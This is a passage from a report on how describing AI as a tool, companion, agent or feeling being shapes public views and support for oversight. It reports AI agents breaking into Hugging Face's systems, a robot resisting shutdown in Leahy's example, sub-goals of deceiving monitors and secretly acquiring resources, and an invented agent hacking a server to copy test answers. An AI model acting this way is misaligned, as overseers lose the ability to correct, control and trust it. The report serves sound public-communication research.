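| Video | Body | Heart | Mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 2.48 | 4.58 |
| Machine | 1.46 | 2.40 | 4.54 |
| Tool | 1.57 | 2.58 | 4.55 |
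| Companion | 2.00 | 3.05 | 5.05 |

Only the companion video reliably changed the ratings, and it raised all three. Telling people that a language model merely predicts words did not reliably reduce how much mind they attributed to it. Body ratings were already near the bottom of the scale, but mind ratings could have fallen considerably.

The companion video also raised ratings of capacities it didn't mention. It covered five of the 40 capacities in the survey, such as having a personality and understanding how others feel. Viewers rated those five about one point higher than people who watched nothing, and the other 35 about 0.4 points higher. "Having intentions" was one of the unmentioned capacities that rose. People who hear that a chatbot cares about them may conclude that it also has aims, much as readers of the sentient Corion story inferred that Corion was more autonomous.

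The companion video raised body ratings because "body" included intentions, desires and free will as well as physiological capacities such as hunger. When Chen and colleagues later regrouped the capacities according to their own participants' answers, the video raised cognitive ratings (5.00 against 4.47 in the other groups) and emotional ratings (2.15 against 1.62), but did not change physiological ratings.

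Both analyses group free will with feelings, so neither cleanly separates agency from experience.

The researchers found the same effect in August 2025, when they repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and ten of the capacities. Participants also answered factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta, which was often wrong or contradicted itself. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta gave language models lower cognitive ratings than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83). Using Theta did not reliably change emotional ratings.

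The videos had much less influence on behaviour. People in every group gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time. The exception was answers in which Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched the machine video accepted 57% of these, compared with 62% across all participants.

The videos also changed attitudes that may matter for regulation. In the first experiment, people who watched the tool video trusted language models' answers more than people who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31). People who watched the machine video felt more positive about the models than people who watched no video (4.98 against 4.48).

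Bullock and colleagues found that people who trust AI tend to want fewer restrictions on it. A message that presents AI as a mere tool might therefore reduce support for regulation by increasing trust, even if it doesn't change how much of a mind people think AI has. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues did not ask about regulation. Princeton University, the US National Science Foundation and a Stanford grant programme funded their work.

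Chen and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Stone's, possibly because the messages were very different. Stone changed the metaphors in a news story, while the narrator of the companion video told viewers outright that language models are social agents. People may pay little attention to whether a journalist writes that a model "learns" or "is trained", but notice when a narrator compares it to a caring friend.

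### Messages that people say would move them

Campaigners have tested messages about AI differently, by asking people which ones they find most persuasive. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It was designed to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

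The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages, whereas an ordinary rating scale lets them rate every message as compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk came last. The low score for mental health was largely due to one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

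Trippenbach and colleagues say in their abstract that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics". In their detailed results, however, it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking can't show how much any message changes people's minds. Suppose a message about jobs persuades 20% of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction persuades 10%. The extinction message would rank last even though it works, and it would also rank last if it persuaded nobody or made people less likely to sign. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need a group that sees no message, as in a survey experiment. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments of that kind on metaphors and other ways of presenting AI.

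People may also misjudge what would make them act. Trippenbach and colleagues found that focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. A theme can therefore do best in a comparison of messages without leading many people to petition.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers they have never experienced, but they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies explain reactions to AI. The low score for existential risk is also weak evidence about how much agency people attribute to AI, because people may find the idea of an AI with its own goals frightening but dismiss extinction as too remote.

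The paper does not name a funder. Its authors work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they openly argue for mobilising the public in favour of regulation. However, they were not promoting the extinction theme, and readers who favour that theme have more reason to suspect bias than those who favour the jobs theme.

There is less evidence about messages that focus on AI's feelings. In a study that Travis M. wrote up for Clearer Thinking, people in the United States rated 16 concerns about AI in October 2025. They were least worried, by a clear margin, that AI might suffer. Most people would therefore have little concern about AI suffering before seeing a campaign about it, though the study did not test whether such a campaign could raise their concern.

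Wilson asked about regulation in a small pilot described on the Effective Altruism Forum. People spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 80% said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. But people often can't tell how much a text has changed their views, and some may report the change they think the researcher wants. Comparing support between people who had and hadn't seen the material would give much stronger evidence.

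### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes this as one of several incidents that year in which agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta intruded on other organisations' systems.

Engagious was testing messages about AI risk at the time. It ran one round of focus groups on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. These were dial tests, in which participants turn a dial to show how they feel about a message as they hear it.

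The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophic risks believable. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, after more details had emerged about the Hugging Face incident, Engagious replaced the warnings with that story. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

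This suggests one reason existential risk did so badly in Trippenbach and colleagues' test. They ran it nine months before the incident, when campaigners had fewer real examples of AI agents causing trouble on their own. People who dismiss a prediction may react differently to something that has already happened. The same themes might rank differently now, but nobody appears to have repeated the test.

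Focus groups are much weaker evidence than experiments. Engagious does not report how many people took part or give any measure of how much their opinions changed, and it names no sponsor in its summary. Participants also hear one another's reactions, so one horrified person can influence the rest.

Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds. The second version acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, which may have disarmed sceptics. Participants then mentioned films such as *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The new script also replaced the argument that AI makes people stupid with the argument that AI is dehumanising. The story of Hugging Face was probably the most important change, but comparing the two rounds can't prove it.

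Even if the story made catastrophe plausible, it may not have increased support for oversight, since people in the first round who weren't worried about catastrophe had also backed Engagious' six policies. These included the "kill switch", government testing and mandatory incident reporting. The Corion experiments showed a similar gap between fear and policy views.

A story about dangerous AI does not address objections to regulation itself. Conservatives in both rounds were more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals in the second round doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

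We can't tell from national polls whether the incidents changed public opinion. Hendrix compares five polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded its question differently, so the range doesn't show a trend.

It is also unclear whether people were reacting to the AI's agency. Engagious's account described a model that escaped, hacked others and used deception. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, published in September 2026, disputes that kind of account and attributes the incident to a series of poor human decisions. Either account gives people a reason to support regulation, since the first may make them fear what AI wants and the second may make them blame careless companies. Researchers can't know how much the AI's apparent goals add to the story's persuasive power unless they tell it both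 ways to different groups.

### Can any of these tests separate agency from experience?

None of these tests isolates the effect of agency from that of experience. The table shows what each message contained and what the researchers measured:

| Study | Agency and experience in the message | Perceived mind measured? | Support for oversight measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, wording | Anthropomorphic terms of several kinds | No | No |
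| Hou and colleagues, danger | Agency, combined with harm | No | No |
| Stone | Human-like metaphors | Yes | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Companion video implied both | Yes | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Varied the theme, not the AI's mind | No | No, only which message would prompt action |
| Engagious | Agency, combined with harm | No | Yes, but without a control group |

The experiments by Hou, Stone and Chen and their colleagues can show that a message caused a change, because different people received different versions. Trippenbach and colleagues' test can show which messages people prefer. Engagious' focus groups are useful mainly for learning how people explain their reactions. The only study in the table that covered policy support has the weakest design.

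Comparing results across the studies doesn't isolate the effects of agency and experience. The messages that attributed the most agency to AI also described hacking, blackmail or catastrophe, while the message that attributed the most experience to it described a caring friend. If people wanted more regulation after hearing about the hacker than after hearing about the friend, the most likely reason would be the difference between a threatening AI and a kind one.

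## How should the risks of AI be explained to the public?

No experiment has yet shown which way of describing AI makes the public more supportive of oversight, so people who explain AI's risks disagree about what to say. Some describe AI as a computer process and focus on the people who make it. Others say that AI now acts as an agent and that calling it a tool hides the danger. A third approach is to explain that AI can pursue goals, and do harm in pursuing them, without feeling anything.

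### A computer process that people control

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. Its March 2026 report advises communicators to add that AI isn't aware or conscious in the way humans are, and to describe the people who choose the data, design the system and use the results. Its August toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), warns against describing AI as having intentions or agency, and against metaphors in which AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows" on its own.

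The institute's main concern is bias. Police software that learns from arrest records, for example, may send more patrols to neighbourhoods that were already over-policed. People who imagine AI as an independent force overlook the people who chose those records, and may conclude that nobody can do anything about the results.

In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by defining an agent as something that acts with forethought and intention and reflects on what it does. Machines currently can't do this, so people who call them agents credit them with power that belongs to whoever designs and controls them.

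The FrameWorks Institute based its advice on interviews, focus groups, a pilot survey and three survey experiments, which included 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. In the pilot, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions and answered the questions again. Their answers moved towards the ones the institute considered correct, but everyone read a definition, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. Only 21% said their understanding of AI had changed.

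In the larger experiments, people who read either of two messages about the humans behind AI agreed less that AI doesn't need humans than did a control group that read nothing. The differences were about 4% and 6%. One was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the other only at a looser 10% level. Both messages also denied that AI is conscious and called for policies to prevent harm, so it isn't clear which part mattered.

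The institute also asked about support for policies, including independent audits of training data and a right to sue companies whose AI causes harm, but its published experimental results cover only beliefs about bias, harm and human involvement. The institute says in its toolkit that presenting AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation. The published evidence for this comes from before-and-after interviews, in which such messages helped people think of solutions like regulating the industry. The surveys did not ask about an off switch or a test for dangerous capabilities. The closest policy was a halt to existing companies' AI until someone had assessed its effects on human rights.

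Critics can object that this definition leaves out what makes newer AI systems risky. A model learns by finding patterns, but an agent built on that model can also search the web, write programs and try another approach when the first one fails. Someone who knew only the definition would have no reason to expect AI to get around a restriction. The FrameWorks Institute replies that the definition isn't meant to be exhaustive, and that communicators can add complexity once people have a clear starting point. That is a good answer for software that predicts crime, but it works less well for AI agents, because the toolkit's advice against describing AI as having agency rules out much of the complexity people would need.

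Calling AI a tool may not keep attention on its makers. When someone commits a crime with a knife, people blame the criminal, not the manufacturer. The institute found that people who see AI as an objective tool similarly tend to blame individual users for any harm, and so underestimate the need to regulate companies. This is a good reason to name the companies and their decisions, as the toolkit recommends.

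The institute also acknowledges that describing AI as a machine that only processes data could make it seem free of human failings, and therefore objective and error-free. That could increase trust in AI and so reduce support for oversight.

### An agent that makes decisions

In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), a session at its annual meeting in Davos, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that AI is an agent because it can learn, change and make decisions by itself. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or commit murder, he said, but AI is like a knife that can decide for itself. Harari also compared AI to the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries who, according to legend, were hired by a king of the Britons to fight his enemies, saw that the Britons were weak and took over their country. He said leaders understand that mercenaries may rebel,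 but it doesn't occur to them that an AI they use in war could take power from them.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper they updated in July 2026, give a more careful account. Chai, a computer scientist, and Railton, a philosopher, treat agency as a set of capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and the actions open to it
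- having goals
- estimating how well each action would serve those goals
- choosing an action
- planning a series of actions and monitoring progress
- learning from the results
- doing all this more or less without outside control

A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and turns itself on when the floor is dusty has some of these capacities. Today's AI agents have considerably more. People still set most of their final goals, but the agents set sub-goals, the intermediate steps towards those goals. For example, someone who asks an agent to buy a cinema ticket doesn't have to tell it which schedules and reviews to check.

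AI agents are risky because they may adopt sub-goals that their users would reject. Chai and Railton's examples include preventing people from interfering, deceiving anyone who monitors the system and secretly acquiring resources. People can't anticipate these risks from a description of AI that mentions only data and patterns.

Margaryan's objection is partly about the meaning of "agent". Chai and Railton don't claim that AI has the intentions and self-awareness that Margaryan requires of an agent, and they see little reason to think that current AI agents have experiences. But the public may still understand the word in Margaryan's sense. The most serious objection to using it is that people could then hold the machine responsible and forget about the company that released it.

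One reply is that blaming an agent doesn't excuse whoever employed it. The king in Harari's story was still responsible for hiring the mercenaries. Chai and Railton say the greatest threat for now may come from how people design, train, use and misuse AI. They also point out that the law already regulates and fines corporations, which can pursue goals without having a single mind, and suggest that it could hold AI agents accountable in much the same way.

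The comparison with corporations could make the problem with blame worse, though. A fine hurts a corporation because it takes the owners' money. An AI has no money of its own, so penalties for AI agents would do little unless their makers or users had to pay. It is uncertain whether the word "agent" shifts blame. Hou and colleagues found that more human-like wording did not, but most of the articles in their study explained how AI works rather than reporting a particular harm.

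Harari's version is also less accurate than Chai and Railton's. He said that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive", but also that there is "zero evidence" that they can feel anything. Both could be true if "will" just means that a system acts to keep itself running, but most listeners will probably imagine a desire to live. Harari said that the last four years had demonstrated this will, but gave no examples. An AI might resist being turned off for a simpler reason than wanting to live.

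There is little evidence that describing AI as an agent makes people more supportive of oversight. In the Corion experiments, the closest test so far, describing an assistant as autonomous made AI seem slightly more harmful and more deserving of moral consideration, but did not change support for bans.

### Goals without feelings

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the World Economic Forum (2022) that even a thermostat is an agent, since it measures the temperature and switches a heater on or off. By this definition, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. AI researchers try to build agents whose actions achieve the objectives people give them.

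According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Stuart Russell*, Russell expects machines to become competent rather than evil, and thinks the danger is that they will pursue objectives people haven't specified carefully enough. Freethink's *How to stop runaway AI* reports his view that AI as capable as humans could threaten humanity's existence unless its goals match human values.

On the Clearer Thinking podcast, the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy used the example of a very capable robot to explain why an AI might resist being switched off. The robot's owner tells it to fetch coffee as fast as possible, so it breaks through a wall and runs over the cats on its way to the machine. When the owner reaches for the off button, the robot stops them. Leahy's point is that the robot doesn't need consciousness or a will to live to do this. It only has to compare the two outcomes and find that there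 will be no coffee if the owner presses the button. Stopping the owner therefore serves its objective better, even though nobody told it to protect itself.

A thermostat would never resist being turned off, because it can't predict what will happen if someone does so. Russell argues that a machine with a badly chosen objective becomes more dangerous as it gets better at predicting and planning, whether or not it feels anything. He proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would have a reason to let its owner turn it off, because the attempt would be evidence that it was doing something the owner didn't want.

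In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), then head of Microsoft AI, describes another danger that doesn't require AI to have feelings. He expected that within two or three years developers would be able to build AI that convincingly seemed conscious, just by combining things like fluent language, a long memory, a personality and apparent motives. He sees no evidence that today's AI is conscious, but fears that many people will come to believe it is and campaign for its rights.

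Suleyman therefore wants companies to minimise anything that makes AI seem conscious. He thinks their products shouldn't claim to suffer or to want to live independently, and should sometimes remind users of the AI's limitations. He calls the study of AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". Microsoft sells an AI assistant, so it has a commercial interest in people not worrying about whether AI can suffer.

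Russell and Suleyman identify two ways an off switch could fail. In Russell's argument, the machine stops people from using the switch. Suleyman worries that people will refuse to use it because they believe the machine has a right to keep running.

Suleyman and Russell disagree about whether AI could become deceptive without anyone intending it, and Russell has the better argument. Suleyman calls this fear "simplistic anthropomorphism", because developers would first have to build systems with memory, goal-setting, apparent motives and the ability to teach themselves. But the owner of Russell's coffee robot wants only coffee, and the robot's resistance follows from that objective and its ability to plan. Chai and Railton report that language models have already misled people who were testing them. Suleyman may be right that developers must build certain abilities first, but they have now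 built several of them, and he gives no reason to think they would also have to build in the deception.

Explaining that AI has goals without implying that it has feelings is difficult mainly because people may not separate the two. Suleyman's list of features that make AI seem conscious includes goal-setting and autonomy, which also make agents useful. People who read that Corion was autonomous also inferred that it was more sentient. A careful explanation of AI's goals could therefore spread the belief that AI has feelings.

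A writer can say explicitly that having goals doesn't imply having feelings. The inference from autonomy to sentience was much weaker in the Corion experiments that specified whether the assistant could feel.

Telling people explicitly that AI isn't conscious can also reassure them too much. In the FrameWorks Institute's interviews and focus groups, some people began by saying that AI thinks for itself and might take over. They seemed less worried after reading that it isn't conscious. The institute considered this a success, but if Russell's argument is right, these people misunderstood the risk, because his coffee robot isn't conscious either. Writers who say that AI lacks feelings should also explain why that doesn't make it safe.

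To explain the danger, it is enough to say that having a goal doesn't imply having feelings, which is true whether or not any AI is conscious. Saying that AI has no feelings would take a side on an unsettled question. Chai and Railton doubt that current AI agents have experiences, but add that scientists understand very little about consciousness. Saying that AI has no feelings also means telling people that they never need to consider an AI's welfare, which would be a serious mistake if AI turned out to be able to suffer.

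### Informing people and persuading them

A message informs people if they understand AI better afterwards, and persuades them if it changes their views, such as whether AI systems should have an off switch. It can do one without the other. A false story about a chatbot plotting revenge might increase support for an off switch. People might also learn from an accurate account of how agents choose sub-goals and keep the same views on regulation.

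The FrameWorks Institute's list of misconceptions mixes false claims with open questions. One item in its pilot, that AI's results are always accurate, is plainly false. Another, that AI *can* develop a consciousness, is an open question about the future, but the institute counted disagreement as better understanding. It reports that even the simplest definition of AI, which mentions only patterns and data, made people more likely to reject the idea that AI is developing consciousness. If the definition caused this change, it persuaded people without giving them any information about consciousness.

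Some of the survey items are also out of date. The larger surveys treated "AI does not need human input" as a misconception, which was reasonable in 2022. It is now only partly a misconception, because agents can work for hours unsupervised, although people still choose their tasks and build the systems they run on.

*VET* (Morris, 2026), a framework for judging claims about AI, applies the same standard of accuracy to warnings and reassurances. Morris, a computer scientist, argues that stories of AI doom may lead the public to overestimate the chance of very unlikely events, and to trust AI too much because the stories portray it as extremely capable. But people who hear that AI will change society as slowly as earlier technologies did may fail to prepare.

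Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Morris mentions that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his early work on neural networks, has put the probability at 10%, 20% and even 50%. A message that called catastrophe almost certain, or the risk negligible, would hide this disagreement.

Some communicators avoid talking about extinction because they think it distracts people from harms that are already happening. The FrameWorks Institute, for example, wants to push existential fears into the background so that people can focus on what they can control. But a 2025 study by Hoes and Gilardi, cited by Morris, suggests that stories about AI catastrophe make people more afraid of existential risks without making them less concerned about other risks. If that is right, communicators can talk about extinction as well as present harms.

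### One incident in four versions

The practical differences are easier to see in a single example. Suppose that a company tells an AI agent to get the highest score it can on a programming test. The engineers have left the test computer connected to the internet by mistake. The agent finds the connection, breaks into another firm's server and copies the answers. Nobody told it to do this, and there is no evidence that it felt anything. (The example is invented because writers dispute what caused the real break-in at Hugging Face.)

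A journalist could report the incident in any of these ways:

| Description of the AI | Report |
|---|---|
| Tool | A company left a test computer online by mistake. During the test, its software broke into another firm's server and copied the answers. |
| Goal-directed system | A company left a test computer online by mistake. Its AI system had instructions to get the highest possible score. It searched for ways to do so, broke into another firm's server and copied the answers. |
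| Feeling being | A company left a test computer online by mistake. Its AI system was afraid of failing, so it broke into another firm's server and copied the answers. |
| Goal-directed system, with a statement about feelings | The goal-directed report, followed by: "This doesn't imply that the system felt anything. A system needs no feelings to do something like this again." |

Every version starts with the company's mistake, so readers always have a reason to blame the company. The versions differ in what they suggest about the AI.

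Readers of the tool version can correctly infer that the company was careless. They may also assume that the software had a fault or that someone was directing it, and that disconnecting the computer would solve the problem. The FrameWorks Institute tested a related inference and found that messages about human involvement made people less likely to think AI can do without humans, but it did not ask whether people would expect the software to find another way to continue.

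The goal-directed version makes that easier to predict. An agent trying to maximise its score may look for another shortcut if the company blocks this one, so the company may need to change the instructions or the training as well as the network. But readers may also infer that the agent has feelings, as readers of the autonomous Corion story did. Corion abandoned its task to follow its own interests, though, while this agent pursues the company's goal by a method the company didn't want. Readers might find this agent either less or more frightening than Corion.

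The version with feelings gives a cause that no evidence supports. Readers might feel sorry for the agent, or think that the company should put it under less pressure. In the Corion experiments, which tested part of this, describing the assistant as sentient increased moral consideration for AI and had inconsistent effects on support for bans. People were also more reluctant to switch off a robot that begged them not to, but that robot hadn't harmed anyone, so it is hard to say how much sympathy would remain after a break-in.

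The final version lets readers draw the useful conclusions from the goal-directed report and discourages them from inferring feelings. Its closest equivalent is the Corion who was autonomous but not sentient. But that Corion definitely had no feelings, while the journalist's statement leaves the question open, so it may do less to stop readers from inferring them. The report's last sentence is meant to stop readers from concluding that an AI without feelings is harmless, but Pauketat and colleagues did not test such a warning.

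This is the most accurate of the four reports and probably the most informative, but there is no evidence that it would be the most persuasive. It also doesn't mention a remedy, so a reader could believe all of it and still not know whether a safety test, an off switch or a more secure network would have prevented the break-in. A journalist who wants readers to judge one of those measures has to explain what it would have done.
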